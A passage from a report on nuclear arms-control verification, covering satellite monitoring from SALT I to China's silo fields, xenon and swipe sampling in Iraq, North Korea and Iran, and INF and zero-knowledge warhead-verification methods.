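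### The freeze that failed in 1964

Coe and Vaynman use SALT I to test their model, in which better monitoring from outside a country can make a deal possible without inspectors inside it. They compare SALT I with a 1964 American proposal to freeze both sides' long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. They argue that the freeze failed and SALT I succeeded because satellites had improved enough by 1972 to replace inspectors.

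The documents from 1964 support the first half of this argument. The United States publicly demanded inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow rejected. Privately, American officials did not want Soviet inspectors either. They feared that checks on re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would expose American designs. They concluded that inspecting the plants was not in the US interest and that they could not judge Soviet compliance without more observation.

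The State Department's *Summary of Actions* records that senior officials, meeting in June 1964, decided not to add re-entry vehicles and guidance systems to the list of parts that the freeze would control. They had not settled whether spot inspections would also need aerial surveillance. They put the role of intelligence in a classified annex, partly because they worried about exposing their sources. So the officials already expected U.S. intelligence to help verify the freeze.

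For SALT I, the appendix relies mainly on later books and chapters by historians and former officials. It does not estimate the detection probability for either case, though the model depends on that number.

The appendix also misdates SALT I to 1979, the year of SALT II, which makes the gap between the two cases fifteen years instead of eight. It wrongly treats the launch of American spy satellites as the change between the two negotiations. Corona had been returning pictures for more than three years when the United States proposed the freeze, and Gambit was already taking sharper ones.

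A more limited version of the argument holds. Corona's cameras improved during the 1960s, coverage accumulated, and officials grew more willing to rely on it. Perry dates this change in stages. Some American arms-control officials concluded as early as 1965 that they could verify limits on launchers without inspectors. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, suggested this publicly in October 1967, and from July 1968 the government was privately ready to accept verification without inspectors. Officially, it kept asking for inspections until 1970, when the Soviet government refused to discuss them further.

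The military was slower to agree. In January 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still objected to relying on "unilateral intelligence", partly because American agencies could not agree whether a new Soviet air-defence system could shoot down missiles. The Chiefs and the civilian officials had the same satellite pictures but disagreed about how much certainty a treaty needed.

### What else had changed by 1972

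The 1964 freeze proposal covered missiles and the plants that made them, which satellites monitor badly, while SALT I covered launchers, which they monitor well. Part of the gain in verification therefore came from choosing limits that were easier to monitor.

The balance of forces had also shifted. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union far behind, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that Moscow opposed it partly for this reason. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers and the United States about 1,050. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, describes the imbalance as a problem for Washington, which was by then concentrating on missiles with several warheads. A launcher limit suited both sides, since it stopped the Soviet build-up but let the United States keep adding warheads.

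Missile defence gave the United States another reason to sign. Nixon's administration wanted a system called Safeguard, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it. According to the *Special SALT BriefNotes*, prepared in May 1972, "We could not get full Safeguard through Congress under any circumstances". The notes also warned that without a treaty, the Soviet Union could have built a comprehensive defence.

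Relations between the two governments also mattered. The State Department's *Editorial Note* describes how President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed in June 1968 to announce missile talks on the day the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969.

Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, said in 1972 that confidence in intelligence estimates had allowed Nixon to enter the talks. Helms had reason to praise the Corona satellite program, which his agency had helped to run, but he was probably right about the need for satellites. Neither government would admit inspectors, and without them or satellites neither could have counted the other's silos. Satellites explain the timing of the limits much less well. Seven years before the two governments signed a launcher limit, some officials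 already thought one could be verified. In those years the Soviet Union caught up in missiles, and both sides found reasons to want a limit.

### Pictures that anyone can buy

During the Cold War, governments kept their best satellite pictures secret. Companies now sell images sharper than Corona's, and independent analysts use them to look for weapons.

In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, announced that they had found about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in western China. They used images from Planet, an American company whose satellites photograph most of the Earth's land every day. China had covered the diggings with inflatable domes, but it had used similar domes at a missile training site that analysts already knew, so Eveleth searched for more of them. The domes stood about 3 km apart in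 a grid. Within weeks, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, and analysts soon identified a third in Inner Mongolia.

Although no treaty limited China's silos, the discovery showed how commercial satellite pictures could ease a problem that Perry described in 1977. To stop a violation, a government usually has to reveal that it knows about the violation, which may expose the satellite or agent that found it. But a government can publish a commercial picture without showing what its own satellites can do.

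Commercial images have the same limitation as Corona's. They showed that China was building silos, but not how many would hold missiles. Lewis suggested that China might fill only some of them and move missiles around, so that an attacker would have to target every silo. Commercial images of the Lop Nur site left a similar doubt about the alleged nuclear test of June 2020.

Companies also take far more pictures than people can examine. In a 2017 experiment, Richard Marcum and three colleagues at the University of Missouri trained an image-recognition program on fewer than 100 Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites, then had it search about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The program narrowed the area to some 2,100 possible sites. Four novices checked these in an average of 42 minutes, about 81 times as fast as a search by eye. They were about as accurate, scoring roughly 90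 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed sites and false alarms.

China is about 108 times as large as the area they searched. At the same rates, one person could check the whole country in about 76 hours with the program and more than 6,000 hours without it. Software could therefore make frequent searches of a whole country practical.

The score would be less reassuring in a treaty dispute. Anti-aircraft sites of that period had a distinctive layout, and the Missouri team had known examples to learn from. A state hiding a banned weapon would try to avoid familiar patterns and could build decoys that resembled them. Image-recognition software has improved greatly since 2017, but it can still detect only what is visible in the image.

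Vaynman's main objection to artificial intelligence is that a state can't tell what the software will work out from the data the state hands over. The objection is weaker for satellite reconnaissance, because the state being watched hands over no data. But a program that can find hidden mobile missiles for a treaty inspector could also find them for an attacker.

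## Isotope detection and the inspection of nuclear programmes

Analysts can't tell from satellite photographs how far a plant has enriched its uranium. They need a sample of the material, though a speck of dust may be enough.

### Why isotopes carry a record

Isotopes are forms of an element whose atoms differ in weight. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a country can dissolve, melt or scrub nuclear material without changing its mix of isotopes much. Enrichment, fission and radioactive decay do change the mix.

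Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for weapons. The early stages take most of the work, so uranium at 60 per cent has had more than nine-tenths of the work it needs to reach 90 per cent. Dust that escapes from an enrichment plant has the same mix of isotopes as the uranium it came from.

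Fission splits a heavy atom into two lighter ones, usually of unequal size, and the mix of fragments depends on the fuel. Plutonium-239, for example, produces about ten times as much ruthenium-106 as uranium-235 does, while a chemical explosion produces none.

Radioactive fragments also work as a clock because each isotope decays at its own fixed rate. Fission creates molybdenum-99 and barium-140 in roughly equal numbers. Half of the molybdenum decays every 2.75 days, and half of the barium every 12.75 days. After t days, the number of molybdenum atoms left for each barium atom is about

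R = 2^(t/12.75 − t/2.75)

which gives 0.37 after five days and 0.14 after ten. A chemist who measures the ratio can work back to the day of the explosion.

### Dust from the first Soviet bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan and did not announce it. Five days later a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan towards Alaska, collecting dust on filter paper. The paper gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, and the Air Force's new detection service treated anything above 50 as an alert. This was its 112th alert, and all the earlier ones had innocent causes.

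Other aircraft then followed the cloud. Chemists at Tracerlab, a private American company, separated the fission products, dated the explosion to the last days of August, and concluded that the bomb's fuel was plutonium. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

The United States did all this without Soviet help, before there was a test-ban treaty to verify. Governments later used the same method to monitor the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests.

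### Xenon from underground tests

Rock traps most of the debris from an underground test, but gases can seep to the surface through cracks. The most useful of these is xenon, which hardly reacts with anything. Some stations in the test-ban treaty's International Monitoring System draw in air, collect the xenon on charcoal and count its radioactive decays. Seismic waves can show that an event was probably an explosion, and radioactive xenon can then show that it was nuclear.

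Stations detect xenon-133 more often than any other isotope. Its half-life is about 5.2 days, so the share left after t days is 2^(−t/5.2). A one-kiloton test produces about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ becquerels (decays per second) of it. Stations should be able to detect a thousandth of a becquerel per cubic metre of air. The table shows how large an area the gas could cover at that concentration, in a layer of air one kilometre deep, if 1 per cent of it leaks out.

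| Days since the test | Share of xenon-133 left | Area at the detection limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 150 million km² |
| 5.2 | 50% | 75 million km² |
| 10.4 | 25% | 38 million km² |
| 26 | 3% | 4.7 million km² |
| 52 | 0.1% | 0.15 million km² |

The first figure is roughly equal to the land area of the Earth. Real plumes are patchy, and the wind may carry them away from any station, but the calculation shows why xenon-133 is good evidence for a few weeks and poor evidence after two months.

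North Korea's tests show how much detection depends on gas leaking from the test site. After the test of October 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton, a station in northern Canada about 7,000 km away detected xenon. No station detected any after the larger test of May 2009. After the test of February 2013, a station in Japan detected the first traces 55 days later, when only about one in 1,500 of the original xenon-133 atoms remained. The station also detected xenon-131m, which has a half-life of about 12 days, and the ratio of the two isotopes was consistent with an explosion more than 50 days earlier.

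If the June 2020 event near Lop Nur was a nuclear test, its yield could have been 20 tonnes. A test of that size would have produced a fiftieth as much xenon as a one-kiloton test and might have leaked none. The lack of any announced radioactive trace is therefore only weak evidence against a Chinese test. Inspectors who reached the site now would be far too late to detect xenon-133.

Stations also detect xenon from civilian sources. Hospitals use technetium-99m for scans, and manufacturers get it from molybdenum-99. They usually make molybdenum-99 by irradiating uranium in a reactor and dissolving it, which releases xenon. A large molybdenum-99 plant could emit 10¹³ becquerels in a day, as much as a one-kiloton test that leaked 0.07 per cent of its xenon. Nuclear power stations also emit xenon, but each generally emits much less.

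Analysts try to tell nuclear explosions from reactors and medical isotope production by comparing xenon isotopes. An explosion makes all its fission products at once, while fuel that spends months in a reactor builds up a larger share of the longer-lived ones. Uranium irradiated to make medical isotopes spends only days in a reactor, so its xenon looks more like a bomb's. The comparison needs short-lived isotopes, and xenon-135, with a half-life of nine hours, is almost gone after five days. Analysts then have to use weather models to work out where the air came from.

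Plants can reduce the problem by storing their xenon before they release it. Scientists have proposed a limit of 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day. A plant that produces 10¹³ becquerels a day would have to hold its xenon for about 57 days to meet that limit.

### Swipe sampling

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, inspects nuclear sites in states that have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire nuclear weapons. Most of its checks, known as safeguards, confirm the type and amount of material a state has declared. Environmental sampling means analysing dust, air or water for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA says the purpose is to verify the absence of undeclared material, but a clean sample is only evidence against undeclared work and can't rule it out, since the traces may be somewhere else.

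Inspectors mostly collect samples with swipes, cotton squares about 10 cm across. Technicians pack the swipes into kits in a clean room, and the IAEA lists the contents of each kit as two pairs of latex gloves, 6 to 10 swipes and several bags. Inspectors open the kit only at the place they want to sample, then wipe surfaces there.

Much of the swipe-sampling procedure guards against contamination by the inspectors. The IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin* explains that inspectors first swipe their own clothing. They work in pairs, one handling the dirty swipes and the other the clean equipment. The laboratory relabels each sample to hide its origin, and after a first screening at least two laboratories analyse it independently.

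In bulk analysis, a laboratory dissolves everything on the swipe and measures the average. This can detect roughly a nanogram (a billionth of a gram) of uranium, and far smaller amounts of plutonium. In particle analysis, technicians use an electron microscope or a beam of ions to search for individual grains. They can also irradiate the sample with neutrons, which makes grains containing uranium-235 leave visible tracks in a sheet of plastic. A mass spectrometer then turns atoms from the grain into charged particles and separates them by weight, so analysts can count each isotope.

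A uranium oxide grain a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains some 13 billion uranium atoms. About 90 million of these would be uranium-235 in natural uranium, compared with more than 10 billion at 84 per cent enrichment, a difference that a laboratory would easily detect.

Analysing single grains matters because an average can hide a highly enriched one. If one grain enriched to 84 per cent lies among 999 natural uranium grains of the same size, the average is only 0.8 per cent, close to natural uranium. According to the IAEA, particle analysis can also show whether material has been in a reactor, how it was made and how old the particle is. The agency reports about 15,000 samples so far, from more than 450 locations in 84 countries.

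### From Iraq to the Additional Protocol

Swipe sampling began in Iraq in 1991, after the Gulf War. IAEA inspectors could not take their usual samples from a bombed nuclear site, so they wiped objects in the wreckage with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium ranging from depleted (with less uranium-235 than in nature) to highly enriched. The IAEA recalled in late 2002, when its inspectors returned to Iraq, that the dust had pointed to secret enrichment. Iraq was a member of the NPT and already under IAEA inspection, and some of the secret work had taken place near sites the inspectors were visiting.

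The IAEA used environmental sampling to check Iraq's successive declarations until inspections stopped in 1998. It also reports finding uranium from three different ore bodies, some of it a by-product of an Iraqi phosphate plant. David Donohue, who ran the agency's clean laboratory, told Reuters (2002) that the laboratory grew out of the first inspections in Iraq, which had shown that the IAEA needed a way to find concealed activities.

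SIPRI wrote in 1985 that very few verification instruments had been developed mainly for verification, and that arms control had mostly benefited by accident from spending on military intelligence. The mass spectrometer and the electron microscope, which were used to analyse cotton swipes, also came from elsewhere. Unusually, though, the IAEA adapted them to a problem that inspectors had brought back from the field.

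In 1996 the agency introduced environmental sampling under its existing safeguards agreements, which let inspectors take swipe samples in places they could already enter. They needed new legal powers to reach other places. The Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997, gives inspectors access to more locations, often at 24 hours' notice, and lets them take samples there. The whole first volume of *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) covers governments' preparatory work from 1991 to 1996. States can refuse the protocol, including those that worry inspectors most.

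### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea submitted its first inventory of nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and inspections began that month. Its officials showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium and claimed that this was all they had ever separated, in a single operation on damaged fuel rods in 1990.

According to the IAEA, inspectors sampled the plutonium and liquid waste from the operation at a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Plutonium and waste from the same fuel should have matching isotopes. The IAEA says its results did not match the declared plutonium and waste.

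The plutonium also contained a clock. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. After t years, the number of americium atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241 is

r = 2^(t/14.3) − 1

That comes to about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Plutonium separated in one operation should therefore all show the same age. According to an account posted online by IPPNW (2023), an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, the samples had differing amounts of americium. The IAEA concluded from them that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied it.

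A history of the IAEA on a United Nations website infers that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. The samples could not show how much more. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, wrote that the IAEA could not tell whether the discrepancy was in grams or kilograms. Using intelligence as well as the inspectors' findings, he thought North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg. The IAEA estimates that a bomb takes about 8 kg, so North Korea might have had too little plutonium for a weapon or possibly enough for one.

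To help establish how much plutonium North Korea had produced, the IAEA asked in February 1993 to inspect two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. North Korea refused, and the next month announced that it would leave the NPT, a decision it suspended in June. In spring 1994 it began unloading the reactor's fuel, which held the best remaining evidence of the reactor's history. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, reported that his inspectors had been unable to take samples properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). That October the United States and North Korea agreed to freeze the plant instead, leaving the question of past production for later. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

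### Iran in 2003

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran then declared the site and told the IAEA that it had developed its centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) by itself and had not yet enriched any uranium. Swipe samples taken at Natanz in 2003 contained particles of highly enriched uranium (above 20 per cent uranium-235).

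Inspectors also wanted samples from the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused at first and allowed swipes only in August, after substantially renovating the building. The swipes still picked up particles of enriched uranium.

Iran said the particles came from imported centrifuge parts that were already contaminated, which contradicted its claim to have developed the machines alone. In October it admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye between 1999 and 2002. But in 2005 the agency analysed centrifuge parts from Pakistan, whose nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had run the network that supplied Iran. The results tended to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched particles came from.

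The swipe samples exposed a secret programme, but Iran had not made the majority of the most incriminating particles. Analysts could establish this only because a third country handed over parts for comparison.

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily until February 2006, when the IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council. The Council passed several resolutions demanding that Iran stop enriching uranium, but Iran continued.

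### The particles at Fordow

By January 2023 Iran was openly enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow, a plant under a mountain. On 21 January inspectors found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges in a way "substantially different" from what it had declared. They took swipe samples the next day and found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 per cent, according to a confidential IAEA document reported by the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

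Iran blamed "unintended fluctuations" during an equipment changeover. This is physically possible, because uranium in a group of centrifuges can briefly become more enriched than intended if operators start up the group while drawing off little product. The South African outlet Daily Maverick noted that the spike could be accidental but was relatively large. The IAEA's document mentioned only particles, so there was no sign that Iran was stockpiling uranium enriched above 60 per cent.

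Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, went to Tehran in March, and Iran promised more co-operation. In May the agency reported that Iran's information was "not inconsistent" with its explanation, and that it had no further questions at that stage. This did not confirm that the enrichment was accidental. A particle shows the enrichment level that some uranium reached, but not how much uranium reached it or whether anybody intended it.

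Inspectors who happened to be on site noticed the altered pipework before any laboratory received a sample, and regular access let them take swipe samples from the equipment within a day. A few months later, it would have been much harder to link the particles to a particular event.

### What inspectors could not reach in 2026

In February 2021 Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol. The IAEA could still visit declared plants, but not undeclared places, and it lost access to the workshops that make centrifuge parts. It was also investigating uranium traces from sites that Iran had never declared. The IAEA (2023) recorded that in 2022 it had dropped its questions about one of these sites, while its board was still asking for information, access and samples to resolve the others.

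On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because of these unexplained traces. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The inspectors had left by the end of the month. Iran and the agency agreed procedures for their return in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

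The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, describes what the agency no longer knew. Little had changed by late November.

| Subject | What the IAEA last knew | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Amount and whereabouts unknown |
| Plants at Natanz and Fordow | Regular inspections until June 2025 | Bombed; no access |
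| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant | Declared on 12 June 2025, never inspected | Exact location unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | Access until February 2021 | Number of centrifuges unknown |
| Undeclared places | Access under the Additional Protocol until February 2021 | No access |
| Bushehr power station | Regular inspections | Inspected in June and September 2026 |

The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the agency believed more than 200 kg of the stock was still at one site. Grossi had said in March that a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan.

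The agency has tried to fill the gap with commercial satellite images. In early 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, but they could not show whether the vehicles were carrying uranium. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe the uninspected plant is in the same tunnels.

If inspectors return, many of the particles will still be there. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so inspectors do not have to collect it quickly, as they do with xenon. Swipes could show whether Iran had enriched uranium above 60 per cent at a plant inspectors can enter. But they would help much less in finding 440 kg of uranium that someone had moved to an unknown place, because inspectors must first know where to swipe.

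In September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The breach concerned failures that the board dated back to 2019, seven years before the referral. The laboratories had done their work, but what followed depended on governments' votes, and Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

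Iran and its critics also disagree about why inspectors are still shut out. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, cites the agency's view that no technical or safety reason prevents access to the bombed plants. Iran told the agency in February that normal inspections were impracticable under attack and threat, and inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". Iran had also shut the agency out of most of the plants that the 2025 bombing missed, so damage alone can't explain the refusal. Iran may fear further attacks, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is would help anyone planning to bomb it, or it may want to hide the uranium. As in Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq, the refusal alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

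In November the agency suggested that Iran readmit inspectors through "incremental steps" (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). A few days later the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

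## Instruments that confirm compliance without revealing secrets

Inspectors who can go anywhere and open anything will miss very little, but few governments would admit them. In the 1980s the United States demanded that kind of access from the Soviet Union, then found that it could not accept the same inspections at home.

### From "anytime, anywhere" to a factory gate

The talks that led to the INF Treaty were mainly about the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads. Satellites had counted silos for SALT I, but the SS-20's mobile launcher could move at night, so American officials thought they needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman date the proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections to the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983. It would have opened almost any missile-related site to inspectors.

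Moscow refused, suspecting that the inspectors would study weapons the treaty did not cover. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could learn in the United States under the same rules, including details of stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Experts who usually supported arms control shared these worries, the CIA recommended no inspections at all, and Washington decided that it could not accept its own proposal.

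When talks resumed in 1985, negotiators looked for less intrusive checks. From 1986 the United States focused on limited inspections, with access to only one production plant. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations, but thought they would detect enough. By then Soviet leaders had also discounted their generals' objections to inspectors. The two sides were still arguing over inspections after they had settled the missile limits.

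The total ban made the narrower scheme more acceptable. Once the deadline for destroying the missiles had passed, a single SS-20 anywhere would prove a violation, so inspectors did not have to count them. Glaser (2020), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, gives totals of almost 2,700 missiles destroyed, 1,846 of them Soviet, and about 850 inspections.

### X-rays, neutrons and serial numbers

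American inspectors kept a permanent watch outside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk produced the SS-25, a long-range, single-warhead missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-25 left the plant in a closed canister, and inspectors needed to know that the canister did not hold a banned SS-20.

American inspectors used CargoScan, an industrial X-ray machine at the factory gate. The image had to identify the type of missile inside without revealing the technical details of the SS-25. In March 1990 the two governments were still arguing over how to operate the machine when Soviet officials sent several missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them. Washington protested, and the two sides then agreed on procedures.

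The Soviet army also moved SS-25s into former SS-20 bases, which had no X-ray machine. At these bases, inspectors measured neutrons, which the plutonium in a warhead emits continuously and which pass through the canister wall. Three warheads produce a different pattern of neutrons along the canister than one does.

Ronald Ewing and Keith Marlow of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, described the detector in a 1990 paper that Glaser reproduces. It held twelve tubes of helium-3 gas in a plastic block about the size of a thick book, with a face of about 750 square centimetres. In a stream of one neutron per square centimetre per second, it counted about 67 neutrons a second, or roughly one in eleven of those that reached it. It did not measure each neutron's energy, which limited what it could reveal about the warhead's design. American and Soviet specialists first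 jointly measured both kinds of missile in the Soviet Union, so that inspectors would know what pattern to expect from each.

The treaty allowed radiation detectors but left the details to a joint commission, and the equipment was not ready when the two leaders signed. *Verification Technologies* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1991) traces the delay to years of Soviet refusal to accept inspections, which had persuaded American agencies that research on inspection equipment was hardly worth funding. In late 1983, Sandia began studying ways to monitor a factory gate, but it did not settle on a design until late 1986, when officials gave it three months to build a full-scale demonstration. It finished the neutron detector after the signing, in a 12-month effort, and both the Soviet Union and American export-control officials had to approve it.

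For the INF Treaty, political agreement came before much of the technology. Engineers could respond quickly because the laboratories had done some earlier work. The technology office argued that more research in advance could let negotiators consider limits they would otherwise dismiss as impossible to verify. It also reported that policymakers found some of the researchers' proposals unusable or needlessly expensive, partly because the researchers did not know what the negotiators needed.

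Tags and seals reveal even less than the INF instruments. A tag identifies an object, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened its container. START required unique identifiers on mobile long-range missiles, and New START extended them to all missiles and bombers. An inspector could check a missile's number against the declared list without learning anything about its interior. But a host can copy a serial number onto a second missile, and may distrust a tag that is harder to copy, especially if it contains electronics that could hide a transmitter. A seal can only reveal tampering that happens after it is attached, so it cannot show that the contents were genuine to begin with.

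### Proving that a warhead is real

START and New START inspectors could also use radiation detectors to check that an object was not nuclear. Glaser calls this an absence measurement. It reveals nothing about real warheads, because inspectors accept the host's declaration of those without measuring them. This works for a limit on warheads, since a state that wants to cheat will hide warheads rather than declare fake ones.

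A promise to dismantle warheads reverses the incentive, since a state could hand over fakes and keep the real ones. Inspectors therefore have to confirm that each object is a real warhead. But the evidence that would convince them, such as the shape and composition of its plutonium, is among the host's most closely guarded secrets, because it could help another country build better weapons or find weaknesses in the host's own.

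In the attribute method, one of two main approaches, the parties agree on a list of properties that a warhead should have and test for each one. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system, which checked for plutonium, a minimum mass and a suitable mix of isotopes. Inspectors do not need a genuine warhead for comparison. But a host that knows the thresholds can design a fake that just meets them, and the thresholds may reveal secrets.

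In the template method, inspectors compare each object with a warhead they already believe is genuine. This is a stronger test, because a fake has to match the original in detail. But inspectors first need a genuine warhead. One proposal is to take a warhead from a randomly chosen missile on active duty, assuming that a state would not arm its deployed missiles with fakes.

Both methods have usually relied on an information barrier, a device that measures the secret object but shows the inspector only a result such as a green or red light. Each side must then trust a machine that the other may have altered. The host needs to check that the device does not store or transmit secrets (certification), and the inspector needs to check that the green light depends on the measurement and not on a hidden switch added by the host (authentication).

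Neither side can easily verify an instrument by examining its electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a modern device may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, which have larger and simpler parts, but both sides must still check the software. Proposals to verify agreements on AI face a similar difficulty with computer chips.

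One partial remedy is to build several copies of the instrument. If the inspectors supply n copies, the host can take n − 2 of them apart and leave two for the inspection. The chance that two altered copies both survive is

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

which for ten copies is one in 45. A single altered copy would survive one time in five, however, and one may be enough to steal a secret. The method also only works if the host can recognise an altered copy after taking it apart.

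### The UK–Norway exercises

In 2007 nuclear-armed Britain and non-nuclear Norway began working together on verifying warhead dismantlement. Non-nuclear states have an interest in knowing that promised reductions are real, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help them acquire weapons.

In a June 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the hosts from a fictional nuclear state, and the British played inspectors from a non-nuclear one. The "warhead" was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt-60 in place of plutonium, so neither side could expose real weapon secrets. Inspectors followed it through a simulated dismantlement, using seals and other checks to make sure nobody replaced it.

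The two countries also jointly built an information barrier that measured gamma rays and displayed only whether the object had passed. Building it together helped each side understand the design, but each still had to check that the machine in the room matched it. In the exercise, seals helped inspectors track an object through the process, but inspectors had no independent proof that the host had started with a real weapon.

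### A test with nothing to hide

Cryptographers have long known how to prove a claim without revealing anything else. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) applied the idea to warheads and explained it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, with the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair, and Bob checks that the totals match.

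For a warhead, neutrons take the place of the marbles. The host shines a neutron beam through the object onto an array of detectors, and dense parts of the object block more neutrons. The resulting image would reveal the design, so the method never records it by itself.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), both sides agree on the total each detector should reach with nothing in the beam, say 1,000 counts. Before the inspection, the host privately preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons a genuine warhead would block. The measurement then adds the neutrons that get through.

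| Detector | Preload | Genuine item adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
| B | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,200 |
| C | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |

Every genuine item gives a count of 1,000 at every detector, which the inspector could have predicted without seeing a warhead. The count varies randomly by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so the fake's 1,200 stands out clearly.

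The host could try to cheat by preparing a preload to suit the fake, with 550 at detector B instead of 750. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which preloaded array goes with which object. If the host presents one fake alongside the genuine reference warhead, with a matching preload for each, the inspector will mismatch them half the time. Detector B will then show 1,200 for the fake and 800 for the genuine warhead. Glaser's (2015) slides on the method put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

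Random variation could also leak information. If the host put exactly 750 counts into detector B every time, only the 250 from the beam would vary, and an inspector who watched many tests could work out that number from the size of the variation. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies randomly. The total then varies as much as any ordinary count of 1,000, no matter how many neutrons the warhead blocks.

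### What the bubble experiment showed

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version without electronic detectors, using tubes of gel that contain tiny droplets of liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, it can turn the droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel and can be counted later. Pressure turns the bubbles back into droplets, so inspectors can test the tubes again after an inspection.

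The "warhead" was a pattern of five-centimetre aluminium and steel cubes under a cover, with seven detectors behind it. The researchers set the expected total at about 1,200 bubbles per detector, summed over ten runs for each object. The P-value in the table is the chance that a genuine item would differ from the expected result by at least as much as the tested item did.

| Item | P-value |
|---|---|
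| Genuine pattern | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fake is the hardest to judge. A rule that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of genuine items would catch it, but one that wrongly rejects only 1 per cent would not. Using more neutrons or repeating the test would make the fake easier to detect.

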